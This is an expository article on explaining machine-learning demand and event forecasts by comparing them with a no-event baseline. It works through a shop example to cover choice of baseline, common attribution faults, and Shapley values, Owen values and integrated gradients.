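# Explaining machine-learning forecasts as differences from a no-event baseline: global and local explanations for decision-makers

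## What it means to explain a forecast by comparison

A forecast model is a computer program, fitted to past data, that uses current information to predict a future quantity or probability. Shops use such models to predict sales, and aid agencies and governments use them to predict floods, food shortages and outbreaks of fighting. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to tell from inspecting them why they made a particular forecast. One way to explain a forecast is to compare it with the forecast the same model would make if some event, such as a promotion, a holiday or a storm, were absent, and to say what accounts for the difference.

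*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) describes a fairly typical model from the grocery trade. For one item in one store, it takes the last 90 days of sales and a record of which days the item was on promotion, and predicts sales for each of the next sixteen days. A single model does this for 174,685 combinations of item and store. Other models also take in what the seller has planned. *EventCast* (2026), a forecasting system for online shopping, uses campaign calendars, public and religious holidays, and the terms of special offers, since free shipping on orders over five dollars affects demand differently from free shipping with no minimum. Kechyn's model receives information only about past promotions, so a seller cannot use it to estimate how much next week's promotion will add to sales.

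In a grocery chain, ordering too much wastes food and ordering too little leaves shelves empty, as Kechyn points out. A planner who sees an unusually high forecast therefore wants to know the reason before placing the order. Without a reason, the planner can only accept or reject the forecast. The item may be becoming more popular, or a promotion may be running. The two call for different orders because a rise in popularity will probably last into next month, while the extra sales from a promotion will mostly stop when it ends.

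*Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) reports that, over 120 weeks, mean weekly demand for one company's product was 162 in promotional periods and 7 in the rest. The company used simple exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent weeks the most weight. This method took no account of promotions, so the company's forecasters regularly adjusted its output by hand. The ordinary part of the forecast was therefore separate from the part added for promotions. A machine-learning model that takes promotions as an input combines the two parts and outputs only their total. Comparing that total with a no-event baseline separates them again.

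### Why this rather than that

A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this rather than that?" by giving only what makes the difference between the two. The "that" is the *foil*, the alternative outcome with which someone compares the actual one. The philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India in his 1993 essay *Making a Difference*. A peasant there blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Lipton thinks they are answering different questions. The drought may explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries.

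Lipton's rule is roughly that a good explanation of why P happened rather than Q cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case being compared. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. If both had it, the syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain the contrast, because a cause common to both cases can't explain the difference between them.

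In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) brought this work to people who build explanations into software. He surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first finding he lists is that people ask why P happened instead of Q, rather than simply why P happened. They tend to ask when something surprises them, and Q, the foil, is whatever they had expected. They often leave it unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" is a good answer only to the first, since being hot is also a reason to turn on the air conditioning. Similarly, a planner who asks "why is it so high?" about a forecast might mean higher than last week or higher than it would be without the promotion. The right answer depends on which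 comparison the planner means, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, shows how much a foil, the alternative used for comparison, can shorten an explanation. If a program labels a picture as a crow, a full answer to "why is it a crow?" would mention the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. An answer to "why is it a crow rather than a magpie?" can leave out the beak and feathers, which magpies also have, and mention only differences such as the magpie's white markings. Miller complains that most software for answering "why not?" questions does not narrow the explanation in this way. It can produce an explanation that bears on the alternative without explicitly using the difference, so the person asking has to work out the difference alone.

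Besides being shorter, an explanation by comparison can help people find what to fix. Lipton imagines being given a complete explanation of why a car is belching black smoke. Many of the causes listed would also be causes of the car's normal running, so an owner who removed one of them might only stop the engine. It is more useful to ask why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*, because the answer will probably point to the faulty part. Similarly, the size of the shop and the time of year help to produce a high sales forecast, but they would also help to produce an ordinary one.

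*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks older theories could account for them even if they were. Miller's survey also reports an objection from Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people sometimes ask a plain "why?" out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. This dispute matters little for forecasting, because Van Bouwel and Weber themselves say that people typically ask contrastive questions about things they did not expect, and a surprising forecast is one of those.

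### Baseline and lift

For example, a shop's model might forecast weekly sales of one drink, in crates. Two events affect the forecast, a promotion and a public holiday, so the year contains four kinds of week.

| Kind of week | Weeks in the year | Forecast (crates) | Forecast minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39 | 100 | 0 |
| Promotion only | 10 | 140 | 40 |
| Holiday only | 2 | 120 | 20 |
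| Promotion and holiday | 1 | 190 | 90 |

The *no-event baseline* is the model's forecast for the same case with the event removed from its inputs. For a week with a promotion and no holiday, this baseline is 100 crates. The *lift* is the forecast with the event minus the no-event baseline, in the units of the forecast. In this week, the lift is 40 crates. In the one week with both events, removing both gives a lift of 90 crates, which is more than the sum of the promotion's 40 and the holiday's 20.

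Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, writes the same definitions as formulas. Let *f* be the model, *x* the plan the shop has made, and *x*₀ the plan with nothing in it: every price at its regular level, and every promotion or display switched off. Then

baseline = *f*(*x*₀)

lift = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)

Nothing else changes between the two runs, which use the same sales history and the same week. A merchant reads the result as a sentence, such as Iyer's example, "the promotion added 40 units".

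The baseline is a forecast rather than last week's sales or the sales of a similar shop nearby. A remark by Lipton shows why this is attractive. He argues that we often compare Smith with Jones only because we can't observe what we would rather compare Smith with, which is Smith himself in a world as close as possible to ours where he did not fall ill. A forecast model reduces the need for a substitute like Jones, because anyone with access to the program can run the same week twice, with and without the promotion. Lipton also admits that his rule works best with two actual cases and fits awkwardly when the foil is what would have happened without some interference, as when a field deflects a particle that would otherwise have gone straight. A promotion is this kind of interference, and the second run of the model supplies the missing case.

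A *driver* is an input, or a named group of inputs, that gets credit for part of a forecast. An *attribution* divides a forecast, or the difference between two forecasts, among its drivers. In the promotion-only week, the attribution is trivial because the promotion gets credit for all 40 crates.

### One forecast or the whole model

A *local explanation* accounts for one forecast. The shop's manager might read, "Next week's forecast is 140 crates rather than 100 because the promotion is on." A *global explanation* describes what drives the model's forecasts overall, such as, "Over the year, promotions raise the forecasts for this drink more than holidays do." *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, says that global methods describe a model's average behaviour, and recommends them to modellers who want to understand general mechanisms in the data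 or find faults in the model.

Global and local explanations cannot replace each other. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the widely used local explanation method LIME, warns that features important to a model globally may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa. At the shop, promotions matter more than holidays over the year, but they contribute nothing to the forecast for a week with a holiday and no promotion. The paper also distinguishes between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting the model to behave reasonably once it is in use. The manager has to make the first decision every week, but somebody has to make the second before the manager receives any forecasts.

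### The smallest change that would alter the result

A *counterfactual explanation* is a related kind of explanation with a confusingly similar name. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses the term for an explanation that gives the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a different result. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 does not get a loan but would have got it with £45,000. The applicant learns what to change or contest without learning anything about the program's internal workings.

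A baseline comparison starts from a change to the inputs, such as removing the promotion, and measures how the forecast changes, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from a desired forecast and searches for a change to the inputs that would produce it. If the shop's van held only 130 crates, the manager might want to know the smallest change that would bring the forecast down from 140 to 130, and the answer could be a slightly smaller discount. That would help the manager plan for the van, but it wouldn't explain why the forecast was 140.

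In flood forecasting, the natural question is often counterfactual. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) examines how much added rain or storm surge would make the highest water level in a 48-hour forecast cross a threshold. When a program searching for such changes could adjust every input, including past weather, with no plausibility limits, at least 99.8% of the changes it found contained negative rain somewhere. A planner who specifies the change in advance avoids this problem, but removing an event can still describe a week that would never occur.

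The literature uses "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate the two kinds of explanation, and that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible results. For a loan, "why was it refused rather than granted?" and "what would have got it granted?" are closely related questions. A forecast in crates has many possible values, so the two questions remain distinct. Kechyn calls his method "counterfactual", but it reveals chosen groups of inputs in turn and measures how the forecast changes, which makes it similar to the baseline comparison.

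### True of the model, true of the world

An explanation of a forecast is *faithful* if it is true of what the model computes, and *correct* if it is true of what happens in the world. "The promotion adds 40 crates" is faithful more or less automatically, because 40 is the difference between two of the model's own forecasts. But it may still be incorrect. If the shop tends to run its promotions in hot weather and temperature is not among the model's inputs, the 40 crates will include some that would have sold anyway because of the heat.

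An explanation can correctly describe how a model makes its forecast without showing what causes sales. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" is true of his beliefs but gives no information about Capricorns. Similarly, Kechyn writes that a large attribution to promotions means that the model relies on that input, "not that promotions cause sales in the world". Iyer found explanations that passed the usual checks and still overstated the true lift. A manager ordering stock for a promotion that is already fixed mainly needs the total of 140 to be right, while a manager deciding whether to run the promotion needs the 40 attributed to it to be right.

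The last distinction is between trust and reliance. *Trust* is a person's stated belief that the model can be depended on. *Reliance* is whether the person accepts, adjusts or ignores a forecast. A person can have one without the other. A manager can praise the model in a questionnaire and still order 160 crates every time it forecasts 140. Another manager can think poorly of it and order 140 because the ordering screen has already filled in the number. Writers on explanation nevertheless tend to assume that trust and reliance go together. Ribeiro and colleagues say that users who do not trust a model or a prediction will not use it, and Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, say much the same of automated systems generally.

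The manager is better served by *appropriate reliance* than by more trust. Appropriate reliance means accepting forecasts that are better than one's own judgement and rejecting those that are worse. Miller notes that if an explanation is meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve better than the true one. That may suit the model's supplier, but it does not suit the manager, who pays for the unsold crates. If head office cancelled the promotion yesterday and nobody updated the model's inputs, a manager who sees only "140" may well order 140 crates. Seeing that 40 of those crates were added for the promotion would give the manager a reason to order 100.

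## Choosing what the forecast is compared with

The shop's manager can credit 40 crates to a promotion by comparing the forecast with one for the same week without the promotion. Other comparisons give different numbers. The busiest week of the year has both a promotion and a holiday, and its forecast is 190 crates. Suppose that the week before it also had a promotion, and that head office added the busy week's promotion to the plan only on Tuesday. The manager could then compare the 190 crates with at least five figures.

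| Reference | Question | Reference (crates) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same week with nothing planned | How much do the promotion and holiday add? | 100 | 90 |
| The average forecast for the year | Why is this week busier than average? | 110.2 | 79.8 |
| The previous week | What changes from last week? | 140 | 50 |
| Monday's forecast for the same week | What news changed the forecast? | 120 | 70 |
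| The last holiday week without a promotion | Why order more than last time? | 120 | 70 |

All five differences are correct answers to different questions. The last two match only because nothing else has changed. If the drink had become more popular since the last holiday, Monday's forecast would already include extra demand that was absent from the old holiday week.

A baseline with "nothing planned" leaves out holidays as well as promotions, but a manager can cancel only the promotion. To decide whether to run it, the manager should keep the holiday in the baseline, which gives a baseline of 120 crates and a lift of 70. What counts as planned also depends on which events are in the data. In one of the grocery data sets that Iyer uses, the plan lists paydays along with promotions and special events, so a baseline with nothing planned also leaves out paydays.

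The yearly average is (39 × 100 + 10 × 140 + 2 × 120 + 190) ÷ 52, or 110.2 crates. An ordinary week falls 10.2 crates below it, and the explanation has to attribute that shortfall to the missing promotion and the missing holiday. The manager would read such an explanation in 39 weeks out of 52. The average also depends on how many weeks have events. If the shop ran promotions in ten more of the ordinary weeks, the average would rise to 117.9 and the busiest week would be only 72.1 above it, although neither the model nor that week's forecast had changed. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests explanation methods on a small set of equations for chaotic motion, warns that an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from the chosen baseline.

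The median forecast, by contrast, is 100 crates, the same as the no-event baseline, because the shop's median week is an ordinary one. But if the drink were on promotion for 30 weeks of the year, the median week would be a promotion week, and the weeks without a promotion would need explaining instead.

Comparing the forecast with last week removes the promotion from the explanation, because both weeks have one. That suits a manager who ordered 140 crates last week and wants to know why to order 50 more, but it doesn't help one who wants to know how far sales will fall when the promotion ends. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains how a language model reads companies' financial documents, similarly treats an empty document as the natural baseline for asking what the whole text contributes, and the previous period's document as the natural baseline for asking what has changed.

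Comparing a forecast with an earlier one for the same date is useful when the number changes between meetings. In *Why did the prediction change?*, Wang (2024) worked with engineers who predict failures of wind-turbine brake pads and might have to explain why a prediction had changed so much over a weekend. Wang's software can hold the target date fixed and vary the date on which the model made its prediction. However, Wang trained a separate model for each lead time, the gap between making a prediction and its target date. Two predictions for the same day can therefore differ because different models made them, even if the new information was trivial.

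A similar past case did happen, but the more it differs from the present case in ways other than the event, the more those differences affect the explanation. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compared baselines for models that read medical data. The patient's own data, altered to look normal, gave better attributions than samples from healthy patients or the average of those samples. The healthy samples could differ from the patient's in structure and intensity as well as in the illness. This gives some support for using the same week without the event as the baseline, though the evidence comes from medical diagnosis, not forecasting.

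### The case for choosing deliberately

Kahneman and Miller (1986) argued in *Norm Theory* that people judge an event by comparing it with alternatives that the event itself brings to mind. They called this set of alternatives a norm. People assemble the norm after the event rather than in advance, partly from memories of similar occasions and partly by imagining how things might have gone. The norm supplies the foil when they ask why something happened.

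Two people can blame different causes for the same event because they compare it with different norms, as the peasant and the official did in Lipton's famine. In an example Kahneman and Miller take from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, a wife blames her husband's indigestion on the parsnips he ate, and his doctor blames his stomach ulcer. The wife remembers many days when he had the ulcer and felt well, so she asks why he is ill today, while the doctor compares him with other people. The shop manager, like the wife, wants to know about this week, while a regional director who sees forty shops may want to know why this shop orders more than the others.

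Much of an apparent disagreement can come from an unstated comparison, as Miller showed in a 1981 experiment. He asked student nurses and graduate nurses why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned the profession, for example that people respect it, and the graduates more often mentioned themselves, for example that they liked people. The difference vanished when he specified the comparison. Both groups mostly talked about nursing when he asked why they had chosen it "rather than some other profession", and mostly about themselves when he asked why they had chosen it when most of their friends had not.

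Kahneman and Miller also hold that a cause must be something that could easily have been otherwise, so the default can't be a cause. Oxygen does not explain a fire unless there was some reason to expect no oxygen. This counts against using the yearly average as the shop's baseline, because the explanation then blames an ordinary week's 10.2 missing crates on the lack of a promotion. Having no promotion is the shop's default, as oxygen is for a fire. A cause need not be rare, however. Kahneman and Miller note that people explain odd driving by the driver being young or elderly, though many drivers are one or the other. A shop that runs a promotion every third week can therefore still sensibly compare its forecasts with a week that has none.

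In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) applied norm theory to attributions. They examined several popular methods based on the Shapley value, which averages a driver's contribution over every order in which the drivers could be added. Most of the methods differed only in their reference cases, yet they produced quite different attributions for the same prediction. They conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

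Their loan example shows how a poorly chosen comparison group can hide factors that contributed to a forecast. A lender rejected an applicant to whom a model gave a risk score of 0.28. The average score of all applicants was 0.14. Against that average, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, and the applicant's credit score, income and debt each contributed 0.00. But the example assumes that the lender accepts only 15% of applications, so the applicant was compared mostly with people the lender would also reject. Against accepted applicants alone, whose average was 0.05, credit score and income contributed 0.02 each and the ratio of debt to income contributed 0.03. These amounts are small, but someone who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that credit score, income and debt played no part.

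Averaging over many references can also hide a driver's effect. For a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour, the hour of the day contributed only 3 on average. But when Merrick and Taly compared that hour with other hours one at a time, the hour of the day was the largest contributor in more than 60% of the comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so its contributions mostly cancelled out in the average.

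Someone who chooses the reference deliberately can choose a flattering one. A supplier could make a promotion look good by comparing it with the slowest week of last year. The best safeguard is probably to state the reference next to the number. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They propose a checklist of what studies should report, including the assumptions behind each attribution.

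### What forecasting software does by default

Many users never choose a reference because the software supplies a default. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting* describes a baseline made of the median of each numeric input and the most common value of each categorical input. In its example, an advertisement on a certain day is replaced with no advertisement, the more common case. The default therefore removes any event that happens on fewer than half of all days. But the full baseline also sets every other input, including sales, to its usual value. If the shop's drink had been selling unusually well lately, part of the difference would be attributed to recent sales, which a no-event baseline leaves unchanged.

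The forecasting company Nixtla offers two kinds of explanation for its model TimeGPT. The first replaces one input at a time with its historical average, or with its most common value if the input is a category. The shop has a promotion in 11 weeks out of 52, so a promotion recorded as 0 or 1 has an average of 0.21. A model that simply adds 40 crates for a promotion would add 8.5 crates for a value of 0.21, so the calculated lift would be 31.5 crates instead of 40. The second, described in Nixtla's *interpretability with shap*, starts from a reference forecast and adds each input's contribution. In its example, the reference is 91.85 units, the promotion adds 0.55, and price and temperature bring the total to 92.01.

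Darts, a free forecasting library, uses the model's training data as its reference unless the user supplies another series. Darts' *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP* states that the explanation starts from the average prediction, which for the shop would be 110.2 crates. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which no longer accepts new customers, lets the user replace hidden parts of a sales history with zeros or the series average, according to AWS's *Analysis Configuration Files*. Zeros represent a product that has never sold. AWS's *Asymmetric Shapley Values* describes the starting point, where all the data are hidden, as the model's "basic behavior," which is hard to explain to a shop manager.

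These defaults are reasonable for an engineer who wants to see which inputs a model uses, but a planner who wants to know what a promotion adds needs a different baseline. Google Cloud itself advises choosing a baseline relevant to the question.

### When the event is what the model predicts

An analyst can remove a planned promotion from a model's inputs and run the model again. An outbreak of fighting, however, is often the outcome the model predicts, so "the forecast without the fighting" has no clear meaning. Suppose a model gives a district a 12% chance that fighting will start next month. The useful comparisons are with the base rate, which is how often fighting starts in similar districts, and with last month's forecast. If the base rate is 3% and last month's forecast was 10%, the explanation has to account for a difference of 9 percentage points from the base rate or 2 from last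 month. An aid agency deciding where to keep supplies would probably want the comparison with the base rate, and an officer who read last month's report would want the change since then.

Comparing a forecast with a base rate also requires choosing which base rate to use. Comparison with the worldwide rate helps explain why a country is more dangerous than others, while comparison with the country's own past rate helps explain why this month is more dangerous than usual. For a country that has been at war for ten years, the forecast could be above the worldwide rate but below the country's own.

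Wang's turbine example uses the second foil, no change. One turbine's predicted chance of brake-pad failure was 5.5 percentage points lower on 30 January 2020 than on 10 January, and the software lists the inputs whose contributions changed most between the two dates.

Past fighting is different because it is usually an input. In *Integrating XAI for Predictive Conflict Analytics*, Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues forecast weekly deaths in 168 countries over twelve weeks, using 48 weeks of counts of armed clashes, air strikes and other events. They had to choose between a baseline of zero events and one of average counts. Their attribution method multiplies each input's distance from its baseline by a measure of the model's sensitivity, so an input equal to its baseline gets no credit. With a baseline of zero, the absence of clashes in a week would never get credit for a forecast. They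 thought that calm might matter to the prediction, so they chose the average.

That is the opposite of the best choice for the shop. A shop usually has no promotion running, so the absence of one explains nothing, whereas a quiet month in a country at war is unusual and therefore informative.

### Ways a baseline goes wrong

Even a well-chosen baseline can be computed badly. A common mistake is to use a combination of inputs that rarely or never occurs. Shops tend to cut prices and advertise together, so if an analyst restores the full price but leaves the "special offer" input switched on, the baseline describes a kind of week that is rare in the model's training data. In the artificial store data that Iyer generated to resemble real shops, a promotion had a 60% chance of running when the price was cut and a 3% chance when it was not. A model can still produce a forecast for the rare combination,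 but that forecast is based on little data.

Analysts can detect this fault directly by counting the past weeks that look like the baseline. If there are none, the baseline forecast is a guess. Another sign is a large contribution from an input that has its usual value. Merrick and Taly describe a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and an explanation method that drew its reference values evenly from the whole range of each input. The method gave almost all the credit to capital gains, although this person, like more than 90% of the people in the data, had none, because nearly every made-up reference person had some. Analysts can reduce the problem by changing linked inputs together, or by taking replacement values from real cases close to the one in question, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* does.

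Past events can also affect the baseline through the sales history. Switching off next week's promotion leaves the sales from a promotion three weeks ago among the model's inputs. For the product mentioned earlier that sold 162 units in promotional weeks and 7 in others, a single promotional week raises the average of the last eight weeks from 7 to about 26. A model that relies on that average, without knowing which weeks had promotions, will give a baseline several times too high. Darts' own example, which forecasts electricity use in Zurich, shows how heavily a model can depend on recent values, since past consumption dominates the explanations. A sign of this problem is a baseline that climbs after a run of promotions and drops once they are too old to be in the model's inputs. Giving the model a record of past promotions helps, because it can then learn to give those weeks less weight.

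Sales can also move from one week to another. Customers who see a promotion may stock up and buy less afterwards, and customers who expect one may wait for it. van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink (1999), in *The Estimation of Pre- and Postpromotion Dips with Store-Level Scanner Data*, note that graphs of a shop's sales rarely show these dips. Households use up their stocks at different speeds, which spreads the dip over several weeks, and a display that stays up for a few extra days can hide it. They looked for dips in sales of tuna and toilet paper by including the prices of earlier and later weeks in their model, and estimated them at 4% to 25% of the extra sales during the promotion. In the shop, that would mean 1.6 to 10 of the promotion's 40 crates would otherwise have sold in other weeks.

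The size of this effect is uncertain. *Decomposing the sales promotion bump with store data* (van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink) found that about a third of the extra sales came from other periods, a third from other brands and a third from growth in the whole category. By contrast, *The post-promotion dip puzzle* found that households do stockpile, but much less than earlier work had suggested, once the analysis allows more fully for differences between households.

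Where the demand came from matters mainly when the manager asks whether the promotion was worth running. van Heerde and colleagues cite evidence that managers tend to count the whole spike as extra sales. To check whether some of those sales were moved from other weeks, an analyst can run the forecast with and without the promotion over several weeks and see whether the lift turns negative before or after it. Iyer switches a promotion off for the whole forecast period, so any later dip in that period reduces the total lift. This misses purchases that customers put off before the forecast period began. If the lift is zero in the neighbouring weeks but the shop regularly sells less than the baseline in them, the model is probably missing the dip. A fall in sales of other drinks during the promotion is a sign that some of the lift came from customers switching from those drinks.

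The last fault concerns the "regular price", which a no-event baseline needs whenever the event includes a price cut. A German dispute shows how much the size of the cut can depend on the definition of that price. The supermarket chain Aldi Süd advertised a product at €1.29 and gave its last price as €1.69, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024). That is a cut of nearly 24%, but the lowest price in the previous 30 days had also been €1.29, which would make the cut zero. The court ruled that an advertised reduction must be calculated from the lowest price of at least the previous 30 days (Euronews, 2024).

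Forecasters need not use the legal definition of the regular price. Iyer uses almost the opposite one, the highest price in the last 12 periods. Problems arise when the model uses one definition and the reader assumes another. In Iyer's audit, a mismatch of this kind was enough to make a model fail a check on its sums. The same mismatch could occur in the shop if the drink's price fell permanently from €2.00 to €1.80 six weeks ago. The manager now thinks of €1.80 as the regular price, but under the 12-period rule it is still €2.00. The model's baseline then assumes a price rise that nobody intends, and the forecast for an ordinary week shows a lift. A lift in a week with nothing planned is therefore a reason to check which regular price the model is using.

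## Computing the difference and dividing it among drivers

Computing the lift, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀), requires running the same model twice, once with the event and once without it. In the shop's busiest week, the lift is 190 − 100 = 90 crates. If the model uses random numbers, both runs need the same ones, because otherwise part of the difference will be due to chance.

It is harder to divide the 90 crates between the promotion and the holiday. A promotion alone adds 40 crates and a holiday alone adds 20, which leaves 30 that appear only when the two coincide. Statisticians call this remainder an *interaction*. The shop's four forecasts fit the formula

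*f* = 100 + 40*p* + 20*h* + 30*ph*

where *p* is 1 in a promotion week and 0 otherwise, and *h* does the same for holidays. The methods of division differ in what they do with the 30.

| Method | Promotion | Holiday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch each one off from the full plan | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Add the promotion, then the holiday | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Add the holiday, then the promotion | 70 | 20 | 90 |
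| Shapley values | 55 | 35 | 90 |

### Switching off, adding in order, and averaging

Switching off the promotion lowers the forecast from 190 to 120, so the promotion gets 70 crates. Switching off the holiday instead lowers it to 140, so the holiday gets 50. Together, these contributions exceed the lift by 30 crates because each includes the whole interaction. Iyer, who uses this method, reports the lift minus the sum of the contributions as a separate item, which would be −30 for the shop. The minus sign may puzzle a manager, since the promotion and the holiday help each other, but it only corrects for counting the same 30 crates twice.

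Iyer prefers this method to Shapley values because it directly answers a merchant's question of what would sell without the promotion. It is the right method for a manager who may cancel one event. But the manager can't add the answers together. Subtracting the contributions of both the promotion and the holiday would give an order of 70 crates, although the model forecasts 100 for a week with neither event.

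The second and third rows of the table start from the baseline and add one driver at a time, crediting each with the change it makes. The parts always sum to the lift because each step begins where the previous one ended. According to Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, banks do the same when their forecasts of credit losses change. Analysts replace last year's loans, economic scenario and other inputs with this year's, one at a time, and rerun the system after each replacement. Mei and Lin object that the order is arbitrary and can substantially change the amount credited to each input.

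In the shop, however, it makes sense to add the holiday first, because its date was fixed long ago and head office added the promotion on Tuesday. The promotion then gets 70 crates, which is what it added to Monday's plan. This equals the switching-off figure, as it always does for the driver added last. If head office had decided on two promotions at the same meeting, there would be no such reason to add either one first.

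The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. The promotion adds 40 crates if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, an average of 55. The holiday adds 20 or 50, an average of 35. For any number of drivers *k*, the Shapley value of driver *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*k* − |S| − 1)! / *k*! ] × [ *f*(S with *i*) − *f*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other drivers. |S| is the number of drivers in the set, and *f*(S) is the forecast with those drivers on and the rest at their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders of the drivers in which exactly those in S come before *i*. With two drivers, the fraction is always one half.

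Splitting each interaction equally among the drivers involved gives the same answer. The promotion gets its own 40 crates plus 15 of the shared 30, and the holiday gets its own 20 plus the other 15. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves this equivalence for climate scientists, who divide the difference between two climate-model runs among several factors. They already had one method that shared out interactions and another that took a weighted average of each factor's effects, and both give the Shapley value.

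Shapley values suit a report in which every crate must be credited exactly once and there is no reason to favour either driver, for example when two departments share the credit for a good week. They are less useful for decisions, because switching the promotion on or off never changes the model's forecast by 55 crates. A manager who cancelled the promotion and ordered 55 fewer crates would order 135 for a week in which the model forecasts 120.

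All these methods agree when there is no interaction. If the forecast for the busiest week were 160, each would attribute 40 to the promotion and 20 to the holiday. Interactions are more common than one might expect, because many effects on sales multiply. In Iyer's artificial store data, a promotion raises expected sales by 40% and a display by 25%. Starting from 100 crates, the two together would give 100 × 1.4 × 1.25 = 175, which is 10 more than the 165 from adding their separate effects. Those 10 crates come from the multiplication alone, and the data also include an extra boost when a promotion and a display coincide.

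### When there are many drivers

Switching drivers off one at a time takes one model run per driver, plus the two runs used to compute the lift. Exact Shapley values for k drivers take 2ᵏ runs, one for every combination of drivers. The shop's two drivers need four runs, ten drivers need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. Software usually approximates the values by randomly sampling the orderings in which drivers are added.

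Every combination must also make sense. Mei and Lin give the example of a new version of a bank's model that can't read the old version's data, and recommend treating such inputs as a single driver. In the shop, a display advertising a discount makes no sense without the discount, so the two should probably go on and off together.

Grouping inputs also affects the amounts. Suppose the shop's model records the promotion as two inputs, a discount and a display, and adds sales for the promotion only when both are on. If the discount, the display and the holiday are treated as separate drivers, each gets 30 crates. Splitting the promotion in two raises its total from 55 to 60 crates and lowers the holiday's share from 35 to 30, although every real forecast stays the same.

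The Owen value, a grouped version of the Shapley value, prevents this by using only orders that keep the members of a group together. The promotion then gets 55 again, or 27.5 for each of its two inputs, and the holiday gets 35. Grouping also reduces the number of runs, which by Mei and Lin's formula is at most 192 for ten drivers in five pairs, instead of 1,024. They advise choosing the groups before seeing any results, because the choice can move credit from one driver to another.

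Several calculations share the name "Shapley value". The one used here gives an absent driver its baseline value. Another averages the model's output over past cases that match the present one on the drivers already included. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares the two on a simple model of how diabetes progresses. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, but the averaging method still gave them credit. The baseline method gave them none. If the shop put up a poster for every promotion and its model did not use posters, averaging could still credit the poster, because cases with a poster are also cases with a promotion. An explanation of what the promotion adds to the forecast should therefore use the baseline method.

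### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a cheaper division. A network's *gradient* measures how fast its forecast changes as each input changes slightly, and software can calculate it for all the inputs at once. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this to develop *integrated gradients*. The method moves all the inputs together, in small steps, from their baseline values to their actual ones. The credit for an input is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

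IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*₀ + α(*x* − *x*₀))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual inputs. In the shop's formula, the gradient for the promotion is 40 + 30α, which averages 55, and the gradient for the holiday is 20 + 30α, which averages 35. These averages equal the Shapley values. The parts sum to the lift if the steps are small enough. Sundararajan and colleagues find that between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are enough, even for a network with thousands of inputs.

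The two methods can give different results. Suppose a sales forecast is the smaller of the stock on hand and the demand. Stock rises from 100 crates to 110 and demand rises from 100 to 130, so the forecast rises from 100 to 110. Integrated gradients credits all 10 crates to stock, because stock is the limit at every step. Shapley values credit 5 to each, because neither increase alone would have raised the forecast. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar example and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. A manager deciding what to buy more of would probably find the first answer more helpful.

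A more serious difficulty is that the path passes through weeks that cannot exist, such as one with half a holiday, and the network's forecasts for those weeks affect the division. If the last term of the shop's formula were 30*ph*² instead of 30*ph*, the forecasts for all four real kinds of week would stay the same, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. But integrated gradients would give the promotion 50 crates and the holiday 40. The Shapley values would still be 55 and 35, since they use only the four real kinds of week. Integrated gradients is therefore better suited to inputs such as price and temperature, which can take values in between, than to events that either happen or don't.

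The straight line from baseline to input is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses a different path and notes that the parts sum to the difference whatever the path. But other paths may give unequal credit to two inputs that play identical roles. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives such inputs equal credit.

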